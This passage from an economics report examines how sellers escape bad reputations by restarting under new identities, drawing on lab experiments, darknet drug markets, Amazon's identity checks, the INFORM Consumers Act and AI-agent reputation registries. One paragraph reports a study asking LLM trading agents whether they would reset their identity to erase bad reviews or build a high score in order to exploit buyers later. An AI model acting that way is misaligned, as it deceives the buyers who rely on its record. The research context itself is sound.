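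When buyers knew nothing about sellers, quality averaged 30 out of 100 and had fallen to about 12 by the end of the 45-minute session. With either fixed names or permanent ratings, quality averaged 71. In another experiment, 34 students could see both names and ratings but could also change their names whenever they liked, which erased their ratings. Quality in that experiment averaged 44.

These students changed names seven times on average. Thirty-eight percent never did, and almost a quarter did so more than ten times. Sellers who exaggerated the quality of their goods more also changed names more often (a correlation of 0.88), and frequent changers made higher profits. So the split Wibral found between steady sellers and serial restarters also appeared in a market with prices. But the earlier experiment, which Yamagishi and Matsuda used for comparison, had only 14 students, and they had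 practiced through several sessions. Everyone also started at the same time, so there were no honest latecomers who could be mistaken for cheats.

Yamagishi and Matsuda then limited the ratings buyers could give. Buyers in some groups could give only positive or neutral ratings, and buyers in others only negative or neutral ones. Students changed names 10.2 times on average in the negative-only groups, compared with 1.8 times in the positive-only groups. Quality was higher at first in the negative-only groups, at 55 against 41, but sellers soon began changing names to erase bad ratings. By the last five minutes, quality had risen to 60 in the positive-only groups and was significantly lower in the negative-only groups.

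If buyers can only criticize, a blank record is the best possible, so any seller with a complaint can improve their record by starting again. Restarting never helps if buyers can only praise, because a blank record is then the worst possible. Ratings that accumulate praise therefore discourage whitewashing more effectively, although they make it harder for buyers to recognize a long-standing bad seller. The comparison included only five groups of students, so the size of the difference between the two systems is uncertain.

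### A small charge for hiding

In *Endogenous Reputation Formation*, Kamei (2015) tested whether a fee would discourage people from escaping their records. Students at the University of Michigan played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, with a new random partner each round. Players earned 25 points each if both cooperated and 10 each if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheat earned 30 and the cooperator 5. Each round had a 95 percent chance of being followed by another, so the game lasted 20 rounds on average and players never knew which round would be the last.

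Each player had an ID number and chose before every round whether to show or hide it. If a player hid it, the partner saw an anonymous opponent, and the player's choice in that round was not recorded. In some groups hiding was free, and in others it cost 2 points each time. Players saw either only how a partner had treated them before or how the partner had treated the whole group.

| | Own past dealings visible | Whole group's dealings visible |
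|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, numbers always shown | 61.6% | 76.0% |
| Cooperation, hiding free | 29.7% | 57.4% |
| Cooperation, hiding costs 2 points | 67.0% | 72.9% |
| Players hiding, when free | 39.5% | 30.0% |
| Players hiding, when it costs 2 points | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Players who hid their numbers seldom cooperated, and their partners seldom cooperated with them. Hiding was still common when it was free, but in groups where everyone's dealings were visible, it became rarer as players gained experience over five games.

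The charge had a much larger effect than you would expect from its size. Cheating a cooperative partner earns 5 extra points, so a player who paid 2 to hide would still gain 3 in that round. Kamei suggests that partners may read more into a decision to hide when it costs something, and so be less willing to cooperate. If so, a small *c* in the earlier inequality may discourage people more than its size alone would. But Kamei ran only two sessions of each version, and the charge recurred every round, unlike a one-time fee for a new account.

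Hiding also differs from re-entry because players kept their old records and could use them again in the next round. It is closer to running a throwaway account alongside a reputable one. A seller who does that loses nothing on the main account, so a charge may matter more here than it would for sellers whose reputations are already ruined.

Researchers have begun to give AI systems similar choices. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates an online market whose traders are large language models, the kind of program behind AI chatbots. One question is whether a seller with many bad reviews, told that it can reset its identity to clear them, would do so or try to recover its reputation under the old identity. Another is whether the seller would cut prices to build up a high score quickly, possibly to exploit it later. The answers are stated intentions, and the wording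 of the questions suggests ideas that the model might not have come up with while trading.

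## Anonymous drug markets: exit and re-entry where no name is verified

Sellers on anonymous drug markets can leave a bad record behind by starting again under any name. Wibral's students could also erase their records, but they had only a few cents at stake, whereas many of these sellers trade for a living. These markets are websites that people reach through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. They look much like eBay, except that buyers pay in bitcoin and nobody checks who a seller is. A buyer who pays and receives nothing cannot go to court, so ratings matter more here than on eBay.

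Most of these markets offer escrow, but sellers often ask for payment before the parcel arrives. *The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets* (Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin, 2017) notes that this is particularly common among sellers with good reputations. *Believe it when you see it* (Norbutas, Ruiter and Corten, 2020) adds that sellers offer discounts for direct payment because the market takes a commission, and because some buyers abuse escrow by falsely claiming that the parcel never arrived. A good record therefore raises *V(old)*, but it also raises the amount the seller could steal.

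### Complaints and lost sales

Bhaskar and colleagues collected ratings from four markets (Silk Road 2.0, Agora, Evolution and Nucleus) between late 2013 and early 2016. With earlier data from the original Silk Road, they had more than 1.5 million rated drug sales. Between 1.2 and 2.9 percent of the ratings on each market were negative, compared with about 0.3 percent in Cabral and Hortaçsu's eBay sample.

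They also sorted 32,574 negative ratings by the reason the buyer gave. About 60 percent concerned delivery, 29 percent alleged a scam and 7 percent concerned the quality of the goods. When a parcel never arrives, the seller may have kept the money, customs may have seized the parcel or the post may have lost it. Most complaints therefore don't show who was at fault, and honest sellers receive some of them.

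Bhaskar and colleagues compared each seller's monthly sales with the share of negative ratings the seller had received the month before, allowing for the seller's usual sales and for changes over time. When 10 percent of a month's ratings were negative, sales the next month were about 20 percent lower, and the estimates for the four markets were similar. At that rate, a single complaint would mean a fall of about 10 percent for a seller with 20 rated sales a month. Cabral and Hortaçsu's figures for a first complaint on eBay imply a much larger fall, of about 40 percent after four weeks. Buyers on drug markets may expect the occasional lost parcel and so react less to one complaint.

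### Which sellers leave

Bhaskar and colleagues counted a seller as having left if the seller disappeared from a market before the month the market closed. Across the four markets, each extra percentage point in a seller's average share of negative feedback was associated with a 1.7-point higher chance of exit (standard error 0.12). Estimates for individual markets ranged from 1.2 points on Nucleus to 6.5 on Silk Road 2.0. These results are stronger evidence than the eBay studies that sellers with bad records are more likely to leave.

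The estimates cover only sellers with at least three consecutive months of sales, which seems to have removed about a quarter of the drug sellers on the four markets (5,094 of 6,990 remained). They therefore omit anyone who took a few payments and vanished after six weeks, just as Cabral and Hortaçsu's sample omitted short-lived accounts. A seller who moved to a rival market counts as an exit even if business was good. As on eBay, the complaints may result from the decision to leave rather than cause it.

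Batikas and Kretschmer (2018) found that sellers on Agora with few past transactions tended to leave after negative feedback, and that this tendency was weaker among sellers with more transactions. Among those who stayed, mainly the experienced sellers tended to widen their range of products.

The inequality for cheating and restarting predicts the difference in exits, since beginners lose least by giving up an account. But the finding does not show that beginners left in order to start again, because one complaint also lowers a beginner's percentage more, and some beginners were probably cheats who never meant to stay. The widening of listings also has more than one possible explanation. A seller may add products to make up for lost sales, or because the business is growing, which also tends to bring more complaints.

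In *Dealing with Uncertainty*, Eschenbaum and Liebert (2022) followed seller accounts on Agora from their first day. The great majority of accounts that dropped out had low ratings, and few sellers with low ratings continued past 100 days. They note that the sellers who left may have come back under a new pseudonym.

Cuevas and Christin (2024), in *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?*, examined eight markets that operated at various times between 2011 and 2023, with about 16,000 seller accounts in all. On most of these markets, sellers with better feedback lasted longer, but feedback scores failed to predict which sellers would disappear within one to three months. One possible reason is that a seller planning a final fraud needs a good record to attract the last orders, and buyers complain after the seller has taken the money. Arrests would also remove sellers with good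 ratings.

### Regular customers and silent ones

Norbutas and colleagues studied how buyers chose sellers on the drug market Abraxas, using data on 10,234 purchases by 3,192 buyers from 282 sellers over seven months. For each purchase, they worked out which sellers the buyer could have chosen, then estimated how much the choice depended on the buyer's own past dealings with each seller and how much on other people's ratings.

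Buyers relied mainly on their own experience and returned to sellers who had served them well. Other people's ratings had a weaker effect, though they mattered more to first-time buyers. An experienced seller with many regulars can therefore survive complaints from strangers, which may be one reason such sellers stay. A seller who started again under another name would lose these regulars. The seller could tell them the new name privately, but any of them could then reveal the connection.

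After a bad purchase, buyers tended to leave the market instead of retaliating against the seller. As on eBay, a buyer who leaves without posting feedback does not hurt the seller's record.

Many buyers do post warnings, however. *The Moral Embeddedness of Cryptomarkets* (2023) analyzed about two million feedback texts from three markets, including AlphaBay and Hansa, and found that moral norms mattered most when buyers were warning others about untrustworthy sellers. A wish to protect other buyers could explain why people rate a seller they may never buy from again.

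### When a market closes

Drug markets also differ from eBay in that the markets themselves keep disappearing, which is useful for studying re-entry. Bhaskar and colleagues list 88 that opened between 2011 and 2015, of which 83 had closed. By a count of their list, 41 of the 83 had lasted less than 100 days. The operators of 37 had run off with their users' money, and police had shut down seven.

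Each market closure forces sellers, including those with excellent records, to open an account somewhere else. Most of the trade seems to survive these moves. On March 17, 2015, just before the operators of Evolution vanished, the main markets had nearly 42,000 drug listings, almost half of them on Evolution. Five weeks later, the remaining markets had 43,622.

A seller who moves in this way wants customers to recognize the new account. *Open Secrecy* discusses this problem after police closed the original Silk Road, when buyers had to work out whether a seller elsewhere was the one they knew. PGP keys partly solve it. Sellers publish a public key, a long string of characters that buyers use to encrypt their delivery addresses, and only someone with the matching private key can read those messages. If an account on a second market shows the same public key and its owner can read messages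 encrypted with it, the owner is almost certainly the old seller or someone who has obtained that seller's private key.

Sellers can therefore use a key to keep a good record, but they can also abandon a bad one by making a new key for free. Keys are weaker than the once-in-a-lifetime identifier that Friedman and Resnick proposed, but they may still make whitewashing less attractive. If honest sellers who move can prove their history, buyers have more reason to suspect sellers who arrive with none.

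### What the Evolution sellers lost

Eschenbaum and Liebert used the closure of Evolution to measure how losing a record affects a seller's prices. Evolution and Agora had been the two dominant markets, and sellers who had traded only on Evolution had to start on Agora with no ratings. Eschenbaum and Liebert used PGP keys to identify the sellers who moved, about a tenth of those on Evolution. They then compared what each seller charged for the same drug in the same quantity before and after the move, using prices across the market as a baseline.

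Most of these sellers had been in the top half of the ratings, many with scores of 99.5 or more out of 100. In their first month on Agora, their most common score was 93 to 93.5, which placed them in the bottom 15 percent. Their prices fell by up to 9 percent on average, and the gap closed after 12 to 13 weeks, about the time a new seller needs to build up a high rating. Eschenbaum and Liebert estimate that sellers lost $4,800 each on average, and that a rating 1 percent higher raises the price by about 1 percent.

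The peak is close to the 8.1 percent discount in the postcard experiment, and this time the sellers had lost their ratings through no fault of their own. But the sellers who moved were a select group. Only a tenth of Evolution's sellers moved to Agora, and those who expected to do badly there had the least reason to try.

The timing of the price fall is also odd. If buyers were paying sellers less because they lacked a record, prices should have been lowest in the first week, when the record was shortest. Instead, prices fell gradually and were lowest after seven to nine weeks. Sellers may have needed time to find out what buyers would pay. But they had also lost money in the collapse of Evolution, and some may have cut prices because they needed cash. Eschenbaum and Liebert assume that the move affected prices only through ratings. They point out that the sellers' rate of sales did not change,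 and that it would have changed if they had been cutting prices to win customers back.

The result also shows that keeping the same key doesn't fully carry over a seller's reputation, since prices fell even though buyers could have looked up the keys. Some markets have let sellers import reviews from elsewhere, which makes the old record easier to see. Cuevas and Christin include such reviews in the feedback they associate with longer survival.

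By a rough calculation from these estimates, losing a record may not be enough to deter fraud. If the price cut averaged half its peak, or 4.5 percent, over 12 weeks, the seller would lose about half of one week's sales in total. A seller who takes payment in advance could gain more than that by keeping a single week's payments and opening a new account.

The calculation leaves out several costs. A seller who runs away with buyers' money must also abandon the key, and so loses the regular customers and starts again as a stranger. Sellers who came back on the same market would have to sell without being noticed by the buyers they had cheated. The true penalty is therefore larger than half a week's sales, though nobody has measured it for sellers who cheated. When the market holds payments in escrow, the seller has no week's takings to keep, so escrow may do more than ratings to prevent this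 kind of fraud.

### Bonds

Many drug markets also require new sellers to pay a bond, a deposit that the operator can keep if they cheat. This raises *c* in the inequality. A bond works best alongside the loss of reputation, because it then has to cover only the part of the gain from cheating that the lost record does not.

Suppose a market requires a $500 bond, and a seller who restarts loses half a week's sales. A seller who takes $1,000 a week could keep a week's payments and leave, but would gain nothing after losing about $500 in future sales and posting another $500 bond. A seller who takes $10,000 a week would still come out about $4,500 ahead. The market could charge larger sellers more, but a newcomer has no sales to base the charge on, and one who plans a large fraud will not reveal it. Friedman and Resnick's calculation for entry fees suggests that a flat bond high enough to deter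 the biggest sellers would keep out most honest small ones.

Many operators ended by stealing from their users, and they could steal a bond too. Any stake, including one lodged by an AI agent, protects buyers only if whoever holds it is more trustworthy than the seller. Operators could avoid part of this problem with an arrangement in which two of three parties (buyer, seller and market) must approve any release of funds. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, people on these markets hardly ever used it for ordinary payments, possibly because it made each transaction more trouble.

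### Counting aliases

Because keys are public, researchers can link accounts on these markets to one another, which the eBay researchers could not do. Eschenbaum and Liebert found 3,005 seller accounts on Agora and Evolution and traced them to 2,344 sellers. About 73 percent of the sellers had one account, and nearly all the others had one on each market. Only 23 sellers had three accounts, and three had four. Two earlier studies they cite found that more than three-quarters of sellers used a single alias or a single market.

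None of the sellers who traded on only one of the two markets had more than one account there. This doesn't show that nobody was whitewashing, because accounts were linked by key. A seller escaping a bad record would make a new key, since the old one would lead buyers to the old ratings. Linking by key finds sellers who want to be recognized, so it would give the same result whether whitewashing was common or absent.

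To find the rest, researchers have to rely on traces that sellers leave by accident, such as writing style or the background of their photographs. These methods can connect accounts with different keys, but the links are only probable, because people who sell the same goods use the same phrases and some copy one another's descriptions and pictures. The 3,005 accounts also make about 4.5 million possible pairs, so a method that wrongly matched one pair in 100,000 would produce about 45 false links. If only a few dozen sellers had returned under different keys, half of all the links could be false. Researchers can estimate a method's accuracy by testing it on accounts that share a key, but those sellers are not trying to hide, and the method may do worse on sellers who are.

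Proof that two accounts belong to the same seller does not show why the seller opened the second one. A seller may want to keep two kinds of goods apart, or may have lost the password to the first account. Sellers on these markets also have a strong reason to change names to avoid the police, whatever their ratings. To count a case as whitewashing, a researcher would need to show that the first account had a bad record, that it stopped trading, and that the second account opened at about the same time or later. Evidence from Batikas and Kretschmer and from Bhaskar and colleagues suggests that many accounts would meet the first two conditions, but how many would meet the third is unknown.

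### When the police posed as sellers

The value of a good record depends partly on how much buyers distrust other sellers. Chua (2021), in *Measuring the Deterioration of Trust on the Dark Web*, used this to study Operation Bayonet, a 2017 operation in which police first closed a market in the conventional way and then impersonated sellers. Chua estimated how each stage affected the return on reputation, which is how much sellers gained from a better record, on Dream, a market that stayed open.

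The closure had no significant effect on the return on reputation, but the return rose by about 41 percent after the impersonation campaign. Chua reads the increase as a loss of trust, because buyers who are unsure whom they are dealing with will pay more for evidence.

The operation also sent sellers from the closed markets to Dream, many of them without ratings there, so some of the change may reflect who was trading rather than how much buyers trusted them. There was also no comparison market that went through the same events without the impersonation. Still, the difference between the two stages is consistent with buyers adjusting more easily to losing a market than to doubting whether a familiar name still belongs to the same person. Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Efforts Help to Erode Trust on Dark Web* reports that the security company Trend Micro found similar worries, and describes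 DarkNet Trust, a new site set up to verify sellers.

A higher return on reputation widens the gap between *V(old)* and *V(new)*, which should make sellers with good records less willing to cheat and start again. It gives a seller whose record is already ruined no reason to stay. Honest sellers arriving from a closed market would have faced the same larger penalty as cheats unless buyers checked their keys. Checking a key doesn't protect buyers if the police have obtained the private key.

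## Amazon and the laws that require sellers to prove who they are

Sellers on the drug markets could return under any name because nobody checked who they were. Amazon checks the identity of every new seller, and since 2023 a US law has required online marketplaces to verify their high-volume sellers. In theory, a seller limited to one identity cannot escape its record, but a marketplace can verify a document without knowing who will run the account. Most of the evidence on how well the checks work comes from Amazon, which can count the applicants it stops but not the ones it misses.

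### What Amazon checks

According to Amazon's *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report* (2026), people applying to sell must provide government-issued identification, business credentials, bank statements and proof of address. Amazon checks these against its own and outside databases where it can, looks for forged documents, and uses images and video to confirm that the identification belongs to the applicant. In its summary of the 2022 figures, Amazon also mentioned one-on-one video calls with prospective sellers.

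Amazon continues to monitor sellers after they register, looking for connections to people it has already removed. It may also ask a seller to verify their identity again after unusual activity. These later checks matter because a banned seller may return with genuine documents, and Amazon has to compare the name on them with its own records to find the earlier ban.

Amazon suspends sellers based on its own score, the Account Health Rating, as well as buyer feedback. The score falls when a seller breaks Amazon's policies and recovers as the seller resolves the violations and fulfills orders. A seller with a low score therefore has a reason to stay and repair the account. But Amazon suspends sellers immediately for a single critical violation, such as a confirmed counterfeit. The old account is worth almost nothing to a seller suspended for counterfeits (*V(old)* is close to zero), so only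 the difficulty of getting back in keeps them out.

In that report, Amazon does not list the documents a suspended seller must supply to be reinstated, but it does say that sellers who fall short of its standards may lose their selling privileges until they can show improvement. Business Insider reported in 2022 that Amazon also bans other accounts it suspects a fraudulent seller of owning, and blocks the seller's business name and physical location. If Amazon can make these links, a ban lowers *V(new)* as well as *V(old)*, since any new account might be closed too.

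### Blocked attempts to open accounts

For four years, Amazon published how many attempts by "bad actors" to create selling accounts it had stopped before they listed a product. The first figure appeared in its *Brand Protection Report* for 2020 and the last in its *Brand Protection Report* (2024), which covers 2023.

| Year | Attempts that Amazon says it stopped | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
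| 2020 | Over 6 million | |
| 2021 | 2.5 million | −58% |
| 2022 | Over 800,000 | −68% |
| 2023 | Over 700,000 | −13% |
| 2024 | No figure | |
| 2025 | No figure | |

Amazon's *Brand Protection Report* (2025) and its 2026 report both omit the count. PYMNTS's *Amazon Recasts Marketplace Fraud as a Broader Trust Problem* describes the 2026 report's new title and wider scope, but these changes don't explain the omission, which began a year earlier.

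Amazon attributes the fall in blocked attempts to deterrence, meaning that bad actors gave up because the checks had become harder to pass. The count alone can't establish this, because it depends on both how many attempts bad actors make and what share Amazon catches. Suppose they make a million attempts and Amazon catches 90 percent, blocking 900,000 and letting in 100,000. If stricter checks then cut attempts to 200,000 and Amazon still caught 90 percent, it would block 180,000 and let in 20,000. But it would also block 180,000 if bad actors kept making a million attempts and got so much better at passing the checks that Amazon caught only 18 percent and let in 820,000. The count also misses anyone who takes over an account that has already passed the checks, because they never apply.

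The count could also fall without any change in the number of people trying. Someone who applied 20 times in 2020 presumably counted as 20 attempts, but might now apply only once or twice because a video call makes repeated applications much more tiresome. Amazon may also have changed what it classifies as an attempt or a bad actor, and it defines neither alongside the figures.

Dave Bryant, a longtime Amazon seller, offers another explanation in EcomCrew's *Amazon Claims to Stop 800,000 “Bad Sellers” in Annual Brand Protection Report*. Online shopping boomed in 2020, so more people of every kind tried to open accounts, and he thinks much of the later fall is the end of that boom. That probably explains part of the fall, but to explain all of it, the end of the boom would have had to cut the number of bad applicants by almost nine-tenths while, according to Amazon, the number of products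 on sale grew significantly.

Bryant does think that video verification has helped. He had seen people on seller forums complain that it made "burner accounts" harder to open, which is anecdotal evidence of deterrence. He also disputes Amazon's suggestion that the people it stopped were counterfeiters. He thinks the vast majority were sellers trying to get around an earlier suspension or using other forbidden tactics. If he is right, Amazon's series is mostly a count of attempted re-entries, and by far the largest one for any marketplace in this report. But his view rests on his experience as a seller, and Amazon has not published a breakdown.

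Amazon's figures on listings are mixed evidence that bad sellers were deterred. Between 2020 and 2024, valid infringement notices from brands fell by about 35 percent, which suggests that fewer bad listings reached the store, although Bryant says that most of these notices concern copied photographs, not counterfeit goods. Over the same period, the number of listing attempts that Amazon's automated systems blocked rose by more than 250 percent. If most bad sellers had given up at registration, fewer bad listings should have reached those systems. The increase could be due to better detection, honest sellers copying photographs, or bad sellers who were still getting in.

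The checks probably discouraged some people, especially those who had been applying again and again, but the size of the effect is unknown. Amazon could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many active accounts it closes each year because the owner had been banned before, which would be a direct count of detected re-entries.

### What a verified account costs

The price of a ready-made account is better evidence of how hard it is for a seller to return. Business Insider found thousands of brokers openly selling Amazon seller accounts. A new account cost a few hundred dollars, and one several years old with an established history cost thousands.

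A new account would have no resale price if anyone could open one for free, so these prices suggest that the checks keep some people out. They also give a rough value for *c*, the cost of opening a new account, in the inequality for cheating and restarting. In the earlier example, a new account cost the seller $10, and fraud was profitable if it was worth more than $90. If the new account costs $300 instead, the fraud has to be worth more than $380.

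That is a serious cost for a small dealer. The postcard dealer in the earlier example lost $112 to $150 a month on a new account, so paying $300 for one would be like losing two or three more months of that money. A seller with sales of $10,000 a week takes in $300 about every five hours. Amazon and Cisco, the network equipment maker, helped prosecute a counterfeiting scheme that generated over $100 million in illegal sales. Even several thousand dollars per account is negligible for an operation of that size.

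Old accounts cost more than new ones partly because they come with a record. A seller who buys an old account pays the broker to avoid the newcomer penalty, so the price difference is a rough market estimate of what the record is worth. The difference may also reflect other advantages of an old account, such as a larger inventory allowance.

These are the brokers' asking prices, and the real cost of coming back could be higher or lower:

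- Amazon may close a purchased account soon afterwards. Some brokers offered a two-week money-back guarantee against this, which suggests that buyers worried about it. If half of all purchased accounts failed before earning anything and the buyers got no refund, a $300 account would really cost $600.
- Someone who can open an account without help does not need a broker, so for that person the resale price is only an upper limit.
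- The prices date from 2022. Amazon reports that in 2025 it worked with Chinese police to detain 151 brokers who had recruited or deceived other people into opening seller accounts. This may have made accounts scarcer and more expensive.

A newer price for accounts would help show which explanation of the fall in blocked attempts is right. Accounts should have become more expensive if the checks had become harder to get past, and cheaper if bad actors had become better at getting past them. Demand also affects the price, but a trend in prices would be more informative than the number of applicants Amazon turned away.

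Not every account transfer is an attempt at evasion. EcomCrew's *The Underground Market for Secondhand Amazon Seller Accounts* reports that companies called aggregators buy whole Amazon businesses, often including the seller account, to expand them. Amazon generally forbids sellers to transfer accounts, but these sales are an ordinary part of the trade. When an account changes hands, its ratings still describe the previous owner. Buyers may then see good ratings that the new seller did not earn, which is a different problem from whitewashing, where a seller's bad record is hidden.

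The sale of accounts also weakens identity verification. Amazon may know whose documents it checked but not who controls the account and decides what to ship. A ban then applies to the person named in the documents, while the person who controls the account loses only what they paid for it.

When a seller's documents identify the person running the account, the police and the courts can find that person and impose penalties beyond a bad rating. Amazon reports that since 2020 its Counterfeit Crimes Unit has pursued more than 32,000 bad actors through lawsuits and criminal referrals, and that more than 290 people have received prison sentences, averaging 29 months. Fewer than 1% of those pursued have gone to prison so far, though some cases are probably still in progress and others were civil. A small chance of prison may still deter sellers more than the loss of a few hundred dollars, particularly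 those who live where the police cooperate.

### The INFORM Consumers Act

Several US states, including Arkansas and California, passed laws requiring marketplaces to vet their high-volume sellers. A federal law, the INFORM Consumers Act, replaced them on June 27, 2023. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which gives that date, enforces the Act alongside the states. Congress designed the Act to deter sales of stolen, counterfeit and unsafe goods, not to protect ratings. But it requires marketplaces to collect information that could link a returning seller's old and new accounts.

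According to FTC guidance, the Act covers high-volume sellers, meaning those who have made at least 200 sales of new or unused consumer goods, and taken in at least $5,000, on one marketplace within any 12 consecutive months of the past 24. Sales count only if the marketplace or its payment processor handled the payment. Some businesses are exempt, such as those that supply the marketplace under contract, publish their contact details and have already had their identity verified.

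The duties depend on the seller's size and on whether the seller responds:

| When | What the marketplace must do |
|---|---|
| The seller reaches 200 sales and $5,000 | Collect a bank account number, tax number and contact details within 10 days, then verify them within another 10 |
| Every year | Have the seller confirm that the details are current or update them |
| The seller takes $20,000 a year | Show buyers the seller's name, physical address and a way to make contact |
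| The seller ignores a notice for 10 days | Suspend the seller's future sales until the seller complies |

A company must also supply either an official identity document for someone acting on its behalf or an official record showing its name and address. The Act allows any method of verifying these details that reliably establishes that they are valid, belong to the seller, and are not stolen or falsified. Every listing by a high-volume seller must give buyers a way to report suspicious activity online and by phone.

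The threshold limits how much the Act can do about re-entry. A seller who returns under a new account starts from zero sales, so the marketplace has no duty under the Act to verify the account until it has made 200. Hui and colleagues' figures for new eBay sellers imply that at least 95 percent would have stayed below that number in their first year. The threshold is also the same whatever the goods cost. A seller of new laptops at $580, the average price in Cabral and Hortaçsu's data, could take in more than $115,000 before reaching 200 sales.

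The FTC describes the Act as a minimum, and marketplaces may go further. Amazon already verifies all new sellers before they can list anything, so the Act adds less there than on a marketplace that would otherwise not verify sellers.

Even above the threshold, the Act does not forbid sellers from returning under new accounts. The FTC's guidance lists duties to collect, verify and display information, but no duty to compare new sellers with banned ones or to tell other marketplaces about banned sellers. Information that a marketplace collects solely to comply with the Act "may not be used for any other purpose unless required by law." Lawyers would have to determine whether searching for returning sellers counts as another purpose. The restriction would presumably not apply to a marketplace that collects the same details under its own rules.

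Buyers can seldom link a seller's new account to an old one themselves. The name they see may be a business name or the one the seller uses on the marketplace, and the address may be just a return address. A marketplace may also put these details in the order confirmation and purchase history instead of the listing, so buyers see them only after paying. The details help a buyer pursue a refund, but a cheated buyer who comes across the same person under another business name may have no way of knowing it.

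A banned seller can also move to another marketplace. Amazon belongs to the Anti-Counterfeiting Exchange, an American industry group that shares information to make this harder for counterfeiters. A seller with a record of late or missing parcels would be outside the group's scope.

### Enforcement since 2023

A week before the Act took effect, the FTC wrote to 50 marketplaces to remind them of their obligations. The first enforcement case came more than two years later, against Temu, which Whaleco Inc. operates in the United States. According to the Justice Department's *Temu Agrees to $2M Civil Penalty and Injunction for Alleged Violations* (2025), the government alleged that Temu had not adequately disclosed information such as high-volume sellers' addresses, and had not consistently given buyers the required ways to report suspicious activity. ArentFox Schiff's *First INFORM Consumers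 Act Enforcement Action Results in $2 Million Penalty* adds that sellers' full names and addresses were missing from order confirmations. Besides the $2 million penalty, the settlement requires Temu to keep records and report on its compliance.

The case was therefore about what Temu showed its buyers, and it did not test whether marketplaces verify sellers properly. An investigator can find missing addresses just by placing an order, but would need access to a marketplace's files to discover that it had accepted false documents.

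The $2 million penalty was also modest. Marketplaces can owe up to $53,088 per violation, according to *Amidst Scrutiny of E-Commerce Platforms, FTC Brings First INFORM Consumers Act Case*, so $2 million is the maximum for about 38 violations. Senators Durbin and Cassidy asked marketplaces how they were complying, with replies due by September 12, 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *First INFORM Consumers Act Enforcement*. No second federal case appears to have followed by October 2026.

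Neither the Temu case nor Amazon's figures show whether the Act has reduced fraud or re-entry. Avalara, a tax software company, says in *Online marketplaces must scrutinize high-volume sellers* that the Act's effect on counterfeit and stolen goods "remains to be seen." A study could compare sellers just above 200 sales with those just below, before and after June 2023. This would be difficult because sellers who wanted to avoid verification could stop at 199 sales, so the group just below the threshold would contain unusually many suspicious sellers.

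Another approach would be to track the newcomer penalty. If verification made it harder for cheats to return, fewer new accounts would belong to them, and buyers would have less reason to distrust a blank record. The penalty should shrink after a marketplace introduces stricter checks, if buyers notice them. It would probably not vanish, since it persisted on Taobao even though new sellers had to upload identification.

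In Wibral's laboratory market, buyers' average return was 25 percentage points higher when sellers could not erase their ratings, which suggests how much a perfect identity check could achieve. The gain on a real marketplace is probably smaller, because identity checks there are imperfect and opening a new account to escape bad ratings is already harder than in the laboratory.

### Costs to honest sellers and bystanders

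An honest person who wants one account has to gather documents, take part in a video check and wait for approval. Most people do this once with little trouble, but it is a bigger burden for someone who wants to sell a few things than for a company with staff to do the paperwork. The Act's threshold spares occasional sellers and sellers of used goods this burden on marketplaces that check only what the law requires. eBay supported the Act partly because a single federal standard would prevent "burdensome information collection requirements." But the threshold also leaves new accounts unchecked, and a marketplace can't close that gap without asking more of beginners.

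Checks also stop honest people by mistake. Bryant complains that Amazon's algorithms often remove sellers and products over infringements that did not happen. As deterrence improves, mistakes make up a larger share of the people turned away. Amazon does not publish an error rate for its identity checks, but if two million honest people applied each year and the checks wrongly stopped 1 percent of them, that would be 20,000 people. If Amazon counted them all as bad actors, they would have made up one in 300 of the attempts it blocked in 2020 and one in 35 in 2023.

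Wrongful suspension does more harm when sellers cannot return under a new identity. On eBay in 2003, a seller who lost an account unfairly could open another. If Amazon bans an honest seller by mistake, it may reject the seller's new application too, because identity checks match the name to the banned account. Honest sellers therefore need a reliable appeal more as marketplaces get better at keeping banned sellers out.

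The Act also reduces sellers' privacy. Once a seller's revenue on a marketplace reaches $20,000 a year, buyers are entitled to the seller's physical address, which for many small sellers is their home. Sellers who work only from home can ask the marketplace to show just their country and, where applicable, their state, along with a phone number, email address or other means of messaging. They can lose this exception if they don't answer buyers within a reasonable time. Sellers who don't know about the exception may disclose their home address to buyers unnecessarily.

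Marketplaces also have to store sellers' bank and tax numbers, which would be valuable to a thief. The Act requires them to protect this data with reasonable security, including physical and technical safeguards. The FTC warns that impostors may ask sellers for their account details while claiming to be carrying out the Act's checks. An honest seller may have only 10 days to work out whether a request is genuine and respond before the marketplace starts the process of suspending them.

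Business Insider found seller accounts that used strangers' names and addresses, and some of those strangers received hundreds of returned parcels from unhappy buyers. EcomCrew describes a man who sold car accessories on Amazon and began finding packages of women's clothing on his porch, sent back by customers of another seller who had used his address. The victims Business Insider interviewed had asked Amazon's support staff for help without success. Stricter checks can make this problem worse. When verified accounts are harder to get, they are worth more, and so are the identities of people who could pass the checks.

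## Registries that let AI agents carry a reputation

Amazon asks for identification before a seller can list anything. A software agent needs only an address to sell services on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Anyone can read the transactions and no single operator can rewrite them, but nobody checks who a seller is, as on the drug markets, and an agent's owner can create as many addresses as they like. Since January 2026, however, agents have had a common standard for attaching ratings to an identity.

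### What agents sell and how they are paid

Agents mostly offer small jobs that one program does for another, such as looking up data, analyzing a market or making a trade. Many buyers pay through x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The buyer's program requests a service, and the seller's server replies with a price and the web status code 402, "Payment Required". The program then repeats the request with a signed permission to transfer that amount, usually in USDC, a digital token worth a dollar. An intermediary checks the signature and submits the transfer to the blockchain. Nobody has to approve the purchase, and neither side has to give a name.

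In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 66 million x402 payments made on 16 blockchains from March 23 to August 26, 2026. About 163,000 buyers paid about 50,000 sellers a total of $6.1 million, and the median payment was one cent. Of the 136,646 buyers who bought something in the 90 days before June 21, only 3,656 bought anything in the next 30. The records can't show whether a language model or an ordinary script made a purchase.

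Escrow with an independent check of the work would protect buyers, but it can cost far more than the service. Ramji and colleagues cite a minimum cost of $1, which is a hundred times the median payment. Most buyers therefore have to decide in advance whether to trust a seller.

### What a registered identity proves

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. It is meant to help agents judge sellers they have never dealt with, and it has three parts:

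- The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token, which belongs to its owner's address. The token can link to a file that describes the agent and lists its services.
- The Reputation Registry stores feedback. A reviewer posts a number and up to two labels, such as "quality" or "uptime".
- The Validation Registry is meant to hold the results of independent checks, for example by someone who repeats the agent's work and puts up a stake, money they lose if they are wrong.

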